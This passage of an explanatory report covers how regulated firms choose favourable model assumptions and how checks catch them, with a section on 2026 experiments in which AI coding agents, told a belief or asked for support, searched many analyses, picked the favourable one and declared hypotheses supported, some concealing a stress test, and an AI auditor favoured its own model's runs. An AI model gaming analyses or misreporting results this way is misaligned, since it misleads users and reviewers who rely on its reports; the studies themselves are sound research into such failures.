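A few very large projects account for much of that. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, prevented more deforestation than they claimed. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found support for 13.2 percent of the credits from 52 projects, which implies a ratio of about 7.6. The two results are not independent, since the six evaluations include work by Tang and colleagues.

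Swinfield and colleagues also tried to identify which choices had inflated the baselines. For 17 projects with enough data, they started from the matched controls and swapped in the developers' choices one at a time. The typical estimate of avoided deforestation was 0.18 percent a year with matched controls and 0.95 percent in the certified documents. Using the developers' reference regions raised it from 0.20 to 0.64 percent, which is 57 percent of the gap. The forecasting models account for about 40 to 78 percent of the gap, depending on how one adjusts for the developers' different satellite data. The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because that adjustment works in the opposite direction. With so few projects, most of the separate steps were not statistically significant.

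The reference regions were easier to reach than the projects and initially had less forest. This could happen even if developers did not search for places under threat, because conservationists tend to protect remote forests, and the land around a remote forest is usually closer to a road. One project in Peru used the land just outside its boundary, an obvious choice that an expert could easily defend. That land was on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest town with a health facility, compared with 25.5 hours for the project.

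Developers' choice of methods provides more direct evidence that they acted deliberately. Swinfield and colleagues report that developers tended to pick whichever approved method gave a higher estimate. For four projects, one of Verra's methods would have produced estimates close to those from matched controls.

### Objections to the controls

Verra rejected the early studies, arguing that synthetic controls ignore the particular causes of deforestation at each project and so "massively miscalculate" the project's effect. This worry is reasonable, because conservationists may step in where they know an unmapped road or mine is coming. The matched areas will then be safer than the project's forest would have been without the project, which will look useless even if it saved the forest.

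*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* tests this objection on 44 projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues asked how strongly a hidden cause would have to affect both deforestation and the location of projects to justify the credits. For many projects, the effect would have to be implausibly strong, according to the University of Oxford. Swinfield and colleagues put it at several times the strength of the most important factor the study measured. Hidden threats are therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but the study can't rule one out at a particular project.

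Critics also object to the satellite data. Developers usually trained their own maps on local forests, whereas the researchers used global or regional maps, which might miss some clearing in the control areas and make the baseline too low. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of map inside 36 projects. The median deforestation rate was higher in the European Union's tropical forest data, at 0.26 percent a year, than in the developers' documents, at 0.17 percent. They could not repeat the comparison in the reference regions, because the documents rarely gave rates there. Some of the six evaluations, including the one from 2023, relied on other satellite data, which they did not test. But the evaluations that used the European data also found over-crediting.

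*A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), a technical review on Verra's website, objects that the study covered only 26 of the 93 registered projects and in practice dropped two of those. That was a fair point in 2023, but the newer synthesis covers 44 projects, or 45 percent of those that were producing credits by 2020.

Researchers who use matched controls also make many choices, such as which features to match and how far away to look. One of those features, travel time, comes from a map made in 2019, after most of the projects had started and might have changed the local roads. Different teams reach different figures for the same project. But the researchers' income does not depend on the number of credits, and they have tested such methods on simulated landscapes where the true answer is known.

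### What the verifiers checked

Both programmes required outside verification. In California, a third party checked the carbon measurements, and CARB then checked that the project had followed the protocol. The New Mexico project could pass both checks because its trees were real and the rules let it enrol as woodland. Neither check covered whether the regional average suited a particular forest.

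Verra's projects also needed an auditor, paid by the developer, to validate the baseline. Two of the methods tested a risk map by using it to predict clearing in a past period and comparing the prediction with what happened. The score, called the Figure of Merit, runs from 0 percent, for no predicted clearing in the right place, to 100 percent, for a perfect match. Early versions of the rules required 40, 60 or 80 percent, depending on the landscape. Later versions set the pass mark at the share of the reference region that had changed during the period used to fit the model, so a score of 3 percent was enough if 3 percent of the region had changed.

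West, Bomfim and Haya cite a review of nine projects with validated baselines, in which the best score was 11.7 percent and three were below 1 percent. High scores are rare in this kind of modelling, so the original thresholds may have been unrealistic. But a map that gets almost every location wrong is a poor basis for deciding how much deforestation to assign to a project. Two maps of the same region could also both pass validation and give very different baselines, and the developer did not have to use the lower one.

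### Baselines set by a third party

Verra released a new method, VM0048, in November 2023. Contractors with no stake in the number of credits now measure average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, over five or six years. They also draw the risk map that determines each project's share of that deforestation. The developer no longer chooses the reference region, the historical period or the projection, and can't replace the average with a rising trend.

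The developer still chooses the site. Someone who knows that a forest is safe for a reason missing from the map, perhaps because its soil is useless for farming, can enrol it and collect credits for protecting it from a threat that doesn't exist. The baseline is also still a forecast, and Swinfield and colleagues cite comparisons in which deforestation across jurisdictions differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. Those errors would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government that expects deforestation to fall has more reason to join than one that expects it to rise. A third party can therefore remove the developer's discretion over the model without preventing self-selection.

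Developers can also push for changes to the contractors' work. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reports that developers complained that early maps set baselines too low, particularly in indigenous and protected areas, and that Verra revised its drafts for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso. The complaints may have been right, since a map can err in either direction. But developers have a strong interest in pointing out baselines that are too low, and few people are paid to point out the opposite error.

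Four of the 26 members of an expert panel dissented when it approved Verra's approach for the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits. Verra called the dissenters' criticisms "at times flawed and inaccurate". Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) described the first credits as still "on the verge of being issued" in April 2026, two and a half years after the method's release. The early evidence therefore concerns how Verra draws up the baselines, not yet whether they match later deforestation.

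Swinfield and colleagues, like West, Bomfim and Haya, want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing a project with matched forests over the same period. Verra already does this for some projects that improve the management of existing forests. Verra (2025) announced 18,326 credits for a project in the central Appalachians whose baseline comes from continuously updated forest surveys. Developers dislike not knowing in advance how many credits they will earn, because the uncertainty makes a project harder to finance. It also makes it harder for them to choose a forest or a set of assumptions based on how many credits it will produce.

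## AI analysts that choose their own assumptions

Investigators in the earlier cases rarely saw the assumptions that a supplier had tried and dropped. AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can log every step. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. The researcher can also run experiments that would be impossible with a bank, such as giving hundreds of agents the same data and changing one paragraph of their instructions.

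Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. Their agents analysed surveys, trials and market prices, but faced familiar choices about which years to use, what to measure and what to leave out. Unlike the banks and carmakers, these agents got no reward for passing a safety check. The researchers instead used a prompt to push them towards an answer. The experiments can therefore show how much such a prompt changes an agent's choices and whether reviewers notice, but not whether an agent would start gaming a model unprompted because its training had rewarded models that passed.

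AI agents disagree even when nobody pushes them toward a particular answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same ten years of trading data on a large American share fund and the same six hypotheses. The agents differed substantially in what they measured. For example, some counted trading volume in dollars and others in shares, and these measures can move in opposite directions. If a share's price doubles while the number of shares traded falls by a third, dollar volume rises by a third.

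### Opposing beliefs and 100 specifications

Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief would push this kind of disagreement in one direction. They chose four questions that divide human researchers: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

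For each question they wrote two short descriptions of a scientist. On immigration, one scientist wanted much tougher laws and thought that immigration undermined support for welfare. The other wanted looser laws and thought that it might increase that support. Both descriptions ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Twenty agents worked from each description, and each agent had to:

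1. fit ten specifications, each a different combination of outcome, measure, sample, control variables and statistical method;
2. look at the results and fit ten more, until it had completed ten rounds and 100 specifications;
3. choose one of the 100 as its main finding;
4. write a script that reproduced only that finding.

Anyone reading the script, much like a bank supervisor, would see a working calculation but no sign of the other 99.

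On immigration, the pro-immigration agents' average estimate of the change in support for welfare, for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, was 2 percentage points (0.020) higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimate. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same survey. On the other three questions, the agents' findings also differed according to their assigned beliefs.

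The log shows that the two groups produced nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and it grew again when the agents chose their main findings. Miao and colleagues call these two stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

Two agents' notes on similar results illustrate the exploration stage. Each had run a simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and decided to adjust for them. That is a good statistical reason, but across all the agents' specifications this adjustment made a positive result somewhat less likely.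 The agent therefore seems to have doubted a result it did not expect, rather than worked out which method would help its side.

The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Specifications based on the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) mostly gave negative results, while those based on the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using a flow measure as anti-immigration agents. An expert could defend either measure, so the choice resembles a bank's choice of data window.

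Miao and colleagues also ran the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, or 40 percent of the gap on the real data. Differences in insight into immigration cannot explain this gap, because the shuffling had removed any real effect. Shuffled data still contain chance patterns, and an agent that tries 100 specifications will find some that support its preferred conclusion.

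### What the reviewers could see

A separate AI reviewer, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 final reports, or 86 percent. Reports from agents with opposite beliefs passed at similar rates. Miao and colleagues then had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 reports from the set, without telling them that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78 percent.

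The reviewers judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, under instructions that "choosing differently is not a problem". This is almost exactly the test for a permissible assumption, so the pass rates show that most of the agents' choices were permissible. They are weak evidence of whether reviewers could have detected the selection if they had looked for it, because nobody asked them to look and they saw a structured summary of one specification rather than the log.

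Two details make the pass rates less impressive. Before the review, another AI agent had checked each analysis for errors and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so the pass rates don't measure the first agent's unaided work. The human reviewers also agreed only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A typical reviewer passed 69 percent of the reports, so some would have failed with a different reviewer.

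### Asking for a supportive result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) compared stated beliefs with outright requests in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran 4,946 analyses of three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. They fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree just because they were answering different questions.

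Each agent received one of five prompts. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third asked the agent to assume it was true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis and to present the most supportive specification as its main result. The fifth added, in capital letters, that this was the agent's primary goal regardless of how it achieved it, and told the agent not to mention in the report that the exercise was a stress test. The last two prompts both prohibited inventing data. Concealing the stress test goes beyond gaming, because a reader would take the report for an ordinary analysis.

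On television news, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most forceful prompt than with the sceptical one. On programming, it was 66 points higher. Most of the increase came from the requests in the prompts. Whether the agents expected the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference.

An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected a third of the runs. The table gives the share it rejected under each prompt, for all four models together and for two of them separately.

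| Prompt | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis probably false | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Hypothesis true | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Find supporting evidence | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Find it however you can | 57% | 48% | 84% |

Many of the rejected runs did not involve gaming. In pilot runs, some agents made up their results, and others repeated published findings about referees from their training data without analysing anything. But the auditor flagged searching through specifications and overstated conclusions far more often when the prompt asked for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not close the gap between prompts, and 43 percent of runs under the most forceful prompt still passed.

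Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and it rejected fewer of its own runs than of any other model's. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have favoured work that resembled its own. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different company's model to review their main experiment.

The two experiments can't establish that a reviewer catches gaming with the transcript but misses it with a summary, because Bertran and colleagues instructed their agents to search aggressively and Miao and colleagues did not. An agent that tries dozens of specifications on instruction leaves clearer traces than one whose analysis gradually drifts towards a belief. The auditor also looked for errors that a summary would never reveal, such as a reported number that did not match the code's output.

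### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also leave its estimates alone and change what it concludes from them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the immigration survey again, asking agents to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three prompts. One prompt was neutral. In another, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. In the third, they told it to try different defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

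The belief changed the agents' methods but barely changed their results. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models, while Codex added more adjustments. For both agents, the average effect moved slightly away from the stated belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 on a standardised scale. By contrast, human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, and neutral teams averaged −0.001.

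The request for supportive results had a much larger effect on one of the agents:

| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | Neutral | Belief | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's support for the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, went from 19 to 26 percent, well within the margin of error. This is possible because Claude Code produced about 53 estimates in a typical neutral run. If a fifth of them favour the hypothesis, the agent has around ten results to cite in support. DTE did something similar when it kept its model's forecast and attributed the whole increase to demand.

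Alizadeh and colleagues think Claude Code reached this result by avoiding decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans contained one. Under the request, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs declared support.

Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Since 18 runs declared support in total, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, no run with a rule declared support. Writing down a rule gave little protection once someone had asked for a particular answer. A bigger change came at the end of the work, where only 2 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. After seeing its results, one run adopted a new rule that counted 16 of 18 effects in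 the right direction as enough. Another acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it used, and chose the looser one.

In a sense Claude Code just did as it was told, and a reader who knew about the request would not be misled. But users can pass on the conclusion without the prompt, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their data and code.

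A user can also get a supportive report without a biased prompt. Claude Code declared support in 2 of 20 neutral runs. At that rate, someone who ran the neutral prompt ten times would get at least one supportive report about 65 percent of the time, and could publish that run's prompt, data and code without falsifying anything. Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 each, so ten runs at that price would cost about $17. In Chubu Electric's Method 1, a person likewise picked one of many honest simulations.

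### Whether a belief is enough

Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone was enough to produce opposing conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect in the same survey, and Bertran and colleagues found a small one elsewhere. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), who ran 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, are closer to Bertran's team. As Miao and colleagues summarise both studies, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but merely framing the task in one direction produced only modest shifts. ("P-hacking" means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.)

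| Study | Analyst models | Results compared | Effect of belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | One finding chosen from 100 | Opposing conclusions |
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 235B | One estimate of a fixed quantity, and a verdict | Modest |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | All estimates, and a verdict | None detected |

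The number of rounds is probably the most important difference. Miao and colleagues made their agents go back to the data ten times and showed them the earlier results each time. The gap was close to zero in the first round, so if they had stopped there, their conclusion would have matched those of the other studies. The other researchers let their agents revise their work but didn't require ten rounds.

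The reporting rule also matters. An agent that must pick one of 100 specifications has to exercise a preference, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate in a run, which would hide any such preference. This difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the average specification in Miao and colleagues' experiment also drifted from round to round. The freedom to choose what to estimate cannot fully explain it either, since similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed that choice in advance, as Bertran's team had done.

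The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues told their agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible, and reminded the agents of their perspective at the start of every round. In their believing prompt, Bertran and colleagues asked for enthusiasm, but also for sound practice and openness about the strength of the evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief only once. They also compared it with a neutral prompt instead of the opposite belief, which halves the expected difference if the two beliefs have equal and opposite effects. With only 20 runs for each prompt, they could easily have missed a small effect on the verdicts.

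The effect of model choice is harder to assess. Belief had little effect on Bertran's older models and on Alizadeh's newer ones, so the results don't show a simple trend toward steadier or less steady agents. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. But the same request changed Claude Code's verdicts greatly and Codex's very little, so a result for one agent may not hold for another. An experiment that varied only the number of rounds would be more informative than another comparison of models. The present evidence suggests that mentioning a preferred answer once has little effect, but that repeated reminders combined with repeated looks at the results can have a large effect.

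### Accuracy and steadiness

None of these experiments on real data can show which agents were right, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated price records for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. The mergers gradually raised prices by 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments.

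Even when the true effect of a merger is known, an analyst who wanted to report a small one could do so without making a mistake. By the end of the period, prices had risen by about 8.3 percent in the affected departments and 4.2 percent across all six. A standard method that averages over all six departments and all the months after the merger gives 1.8 percent, because it includes the months before the effect had built up.

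Allen and Peterson asked 14 models to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt tended to move their estimates furthest towards zero when the user wanted no effect. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 cut their estimates sharply. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse the data in more ways, and is better at inferring which result the user wants, has more scope to produce that result.

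Allen and Peterson's measure of steadiness may exaggerate the pattern because it divides the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. A fall of two percentage points counts as a shift of one half from a neutral estimate of 4 percent and one tenth from 20 percent, so a model that badly overestimates the effect looks steadier even when its estimate moves by the same amount. But they found a similar decline in a separate score for the quality of the whole analysis, which also fell most under pressure for the models that did best without pressure.

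AI companies have since released stronger models than any in these experiments. The newer models should produce fewer of the crude failures that Bertran and colleagues' auditor caught, such as invented results and estimates of the wrong quantity. But they may be no less likely to search for the answer a user wants, and the answers they find will probably be easier to defend.

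## Which checks caught the gaming and which missed it

In most of the banking, nuclear, emissions and carbon-offset cases, something other than the regulator's routine review of the model revealed the problem. The times in the table are rough and run from the first known use of the choice to the first clear evidence against it.

| Case | Choice | Permitted? | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
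| German banks | Low default estimates where they reduced capital | Apparently | Researchers' comparison with other banks and with actual defaults | About 7 years |
| JPMorgan | New risk model during a limit breach | Partly | Trading losses | About 4 months |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Leaving out an earthquake | Yes | The tsunami | Nearly 9 years |
| Hamaoka | Picking a convenient simulated wave | No, because the company described another method | A whistleblower | About 13 years |
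| European fuel tests | Favourable test conditions | Mostly | Drivers' fuel records and independent laboratories | About a decade |
| Hyundai and Kia | Favourable coastdown runs | Disputed | The EPA's own tests | 1–2 years |
| DTE | Attributing all extra emissions to demand | Disputed | The EPA's examination of the calculation | Under a year |
| California forest credits | Logging plans set at the regional average | Yes | Researchers' recalculated averages | Several years |
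| Tropical forest credits | Favourable reference regions and forecasts | Mostly | Comparison with matched forests | Several years |

### Reviewing documents against the rules

A reviewer who compares a model's documents with the rules can find arithmetic errors, missing approvals and data windows that are too short. But the reviewer can't object to a choice that the documents leave out. Chubu Electric described an acceptable method for selecting waves, and the NRA accepted the result without learning that the company had used a different method. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them.

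Regulators can also have the evidence and not act on it. JPMorgan's London office broke the bank's risk rules 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013). The bank's reports to the OCC showed hundreds of breaches, but OCC officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

Document review was effective against DTE, at least in that the EPA spotted the assumption quickly. The rules required DTE to report the emissions it was excluding as a separate number, and that number equaled the whole increase. If the company had reached the same result by adjusting dozens of inputs to its forecast, the EPA would have had much less to question.

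### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many markets, the company under review pays the outside auditor who reviews its documents. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study of 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found significantly overstated their benefits. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active at the end of 2024, 64 percent had validated at least one of these projects.

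This shows that the problem went well beyond a few careless firms, but it is weak evidence of how often an auditor makes a mistake. Even with a 5 percent chance of passing a bad project each time, an auditor who validates 20 projects has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one bad one.

Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real cuts in emissions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they think auditors fail mainly because of "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" towards the client.

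Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when those incentives change. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Many audits cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

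1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well the two sets of readings agreed.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false passes by 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

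Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The old system already had strict rules. It barred auditors from staying at one plant for more than three years in a row, and those who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also concerned false reports rather than permitted assumptions. A pollution reading has a true value, and another team can measure nearly the same thing a week or two later. Nobody can measure a hypothetical deforestation baseline, and an auditor who accepts a convenient reference region has not reported anything false. Random assignment and central payment would still remove the auditor's reason to please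 the developer, but without repeat measurements it would be hard to reward accuracy, and the improvement might be much smaller.

### Backtesting

Backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened, is a weak test of how the model handles rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent (0.99^10). A supplier that leaves the event out of its model will therefore usually pass a ten-year backtest.

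| How often the event really happens | Chance of 10 clean years | Chance of 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| Once in 20 years | 60% | 0.6% |
| Once in 100 years | 90% | 37% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that an event happens once in 20 years or once in 100. Ten years without the event should raise the regulator's confidence in the rarer figure only to about 60 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event is rarer than once in 100 years would take about 300 years without one. Showing the same for the nuclear standard of once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000.

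Models are easier to test when the events they predict are more frequent, but even loan defaults can be too rare for a good test. Colliard calls credit-risk models extremely difficult to backtest, because they usually predict a year ahead and there is little data. A bank with 200 borrowers might give each a 0.38 percent chance of default when the true chance is twice that. If the defaults are independent, the bank will still see no defaults in about one year out of five. The German researchers found the shortfall by pooling loans from 45 banks, while supervisors mostly looked at one model at a time.

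A backtest can also help the party gaming the model. JPMorgan's trading office could cite the old model's clean record to argue for a less cautious model, and DTE could produce a clean record by limiting how much its plant ran.

### Independent re-measurement

The EPA could catch Hyundai and Kia without knowing how they had chosen their coastdown runs. Tietge and colleagues found that the United States had the most extensive checks of the four car markets they studied. American regulators verified coastdown results and tested cars both from the production line and already in use. Tietge and colleagues credit these checks, along with fines, for the slower growth of the American gap. Because the United States had both, the comparison with Europe can't show which mattered more.

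A checker can re-measure only something that already exists and is accessible, such as a car but not a future earthquake. The checker also needs to know what the supplier reported, and most of the European authorities that ICCT asked did not disclose that information.

Data from ordinary use are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. Tietge and colleagues gathered fuel records for more than 1.5 million cars in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown in all four places. Drivers' habits and new vehicle technologies can also widen this gap, so the records show that the official figures are wrong but not that anyone distorted them deliberately.

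### A rival model run by the regulator

A regulator can avoid relying on a firm's assumptions by building its own model. The US Federal Reserve does this in its annual stress test, which estimates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis. A bank that knows the Fed's assumptions can still choose its assets to suit them. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a 2016 warning by Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

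Leitner and Williams (2023) show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that keeping the model secret can also lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better, for example if a capital shortfall would do little harm.

The Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to seek comment on publishing its stress test models, along with drafts of the 2026 scenarios, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. The Federal Reserve (2025) published the formal notice that November. For the 2026 test, the Fed generally kept the previous year's models while it reviewed the comments, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Publishing the models would let outsiders find mistakes in them, but it would also let banks find where they understate risk, much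 as some forest owners benefited from California's published averages.

A rival model only helps if somebody acts on its results. JPMorgan's central modelling team had a model that showed a possible loss of 6.3 billion dollars. The trading office objected, and it kept trading even after the head of the team explained that the office had added 33 billion dollars of credit derivatives in seven weeks (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

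Rerunning a company's own model with one change, as the EPA's expert did with DTE's, takes less work than building a new one. It can isolate the effect of one assumption, but it keeps every other assumption the company chose.

### Comparing many suppliers on the same case

Two banks that lend to the same company should estimate about the same chance of default. Comparing their estimates doesn't require knowing the correct one, and it produced the best evidence of gaming in both Germany and the United States. The DTE unit and Hamaoka couldn't be checked this way because no second supplier had an independent model of either.

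The comparison also misses an error that everyone shares. If nine out of ten banks lower an estimate from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent, the average is 0.32 percent and the honest bank is the outlier. A supervisor who pushes outliers towards the average would make the only accurate estimate less accurate. Japan's nuclear operators all used the same tsunami method, so comparing them would have revealed little about the earthquakes that method left out. Supervisors also need to check the average against outcomes, as the German researchers did.

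### Floors and fixed parameters

With floors and standard parameters, the regulator does not have to prove why a supplier chose a favourable assumption. The Senate committee also expected standard models to be cheaper to supervise.

The drawback of fixed numbers is that they reflect differences in risk less accurately. Suppose a safe loan should have 2 euros of capital behind it and a risky loan 10. If the rule requires 6 for both, the bank holds too much capital against the safe loan and too little against the risky one, which also pays more interest. Even with no model to game, the bank then has a reason to move towards risky loans.

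Colliard points out that a floor can also increase gaming among the banks it does not bind. The floor binds mainly on the safest banks, which respond by lending less. This raises interest rates and makes lending more profitable for riskier banks that are still above the floor, and they can lend more by reporting a more optimistic model. Colliard would instead make capital requirements respond less steeply to reported risk across the whole range.

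This result depends on banks choosing their models strategically. Colliard accepts that if low estimates are honest mistakes, a minimum ratio of capital to total lending may be a sensible remedy. The argument is also theoretical. It shows that the effect on interest rates could undermine a floor, but not that the effect is large enough to do so in practice.

A fixed rule can also become a target, as California's floor did for forest developers and the utility factor did for makers of plug-in hybrids.

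### Access to discarded runs

Records of the rejected alternatives are the most direct evidence of gaming. Chubu Electric stopped defending its wave selection soon after the NRA asked for the contractor's original reports. But a regulator can't count on finding such records, because a supplier may never have kept them or may rewrite data during an inquiry, as Jiji Press reported Chubu Electric did. It would be safer to have someone else store the runs as the supplier makes them.

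If a regulator can demand every run, though, a firm may decide to do fewer of them. In the example from Leitner and Yilmaz, a bank under full inspection builds only a crude model, and one that nobody inspects also builds a sharp model for its own use. Their numbers can also show what happens in between. Let q be the chance that the regulator finds the sharp model. The bank's shareholders can then expect to gain:

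- 18.5 cents if the bank builds only the crude model;
- 20.5 cents if it builds both and the regulator does not find the sharp one;
- 15 cents if it builds both and the regulator finds the sharp one.

Building both is worthwhile as long as 20.5 − 5.5q is at least 18.5, which holds until q reaches about 36 percent. The expected combined gain to shareholders and creditors rises from 10 cents with no inspection to 11.8 cents at 36 percent. Above that it drops to 5 cents, because the bank stops building the sharp model. Random inspection can therefore work better than never inspecting or always inspecting, provided the bank believes the regulator will stick to the announced rate.

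The best inspection rate, q, depends on how much the bank gains from better information. If it gains a lot, it will build good risk models even under full inspection, so the regulator should inspect everything. If it gains very little, almost any inspection will deter it from building them, so the regulator might as well inspect what little it produces. Inspecting less makes sense only between these extremes. A regulator would struggle to tell where a particular bank lies, so the theoretical model is more useful as a warning than as a guide to setting q.

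The warning applies to some attractive reforms. The Senate committee asked regulators to consider whether banks should still be allowed to use one set of trading-risk models for regulators and another for themselves. Leitner and Yilmaz give a reason to allow this. They also suggest that regulators should sometimes avoid basing capital requirements on what they can infer from a bank's behaviour, such as the interest rates it charges. The German researchers used those rates as evidence of what banks believed, but if supervisors did so routinely, banks might put less effort into assessing their risks.

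Better public models have the opposite effect. If the regulator already has a fairly precise model, a bank gains less by staying ignorant, so it produces more information of its own. A rival model has this advantage even when it is less accurate than the bank's.

### Whistleblowers

An insider can report why a firm made a choice, which reviewers can't work out from the finished document. The tip about Hamaoka reached the NRA through a reporting system under Japan's nuclear reactor law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). Even then, the NRA took another eight months to request the records that settled the matter.

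The whistleblower also had something definite to report, because Chubu Electric was not doing what it had told the NRA it was doing. A bank analyst who sees a colleague pick the data window with the lowest default rate has a weaker complaint, because nothing in the report is false or forbidden. Laws that protect people who report violations may not cover an employee who reports a permitted choice made for a bad reason.

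### Penalties

Penalties can make honest reporting worthwhile even when the regulator can't tell which model is right. Colliard proposes fining a bank when its losses are unlikely under the model it reported. In an invented example, reporting an optimistic model saves a bank 1 million euros a year. The yearly chance of a large loss is 1 percent under that model and 10 percent under a cautious one. The regulator fines a bank 12 million euros if it reported the optimistic model and then suffers a large loss. The expected fine is therefore 120,000 euros a year if the optimistic model is right and 1.2 million if the cautious one is, so the bank gains from reporting the optimistic model only when that model is right.

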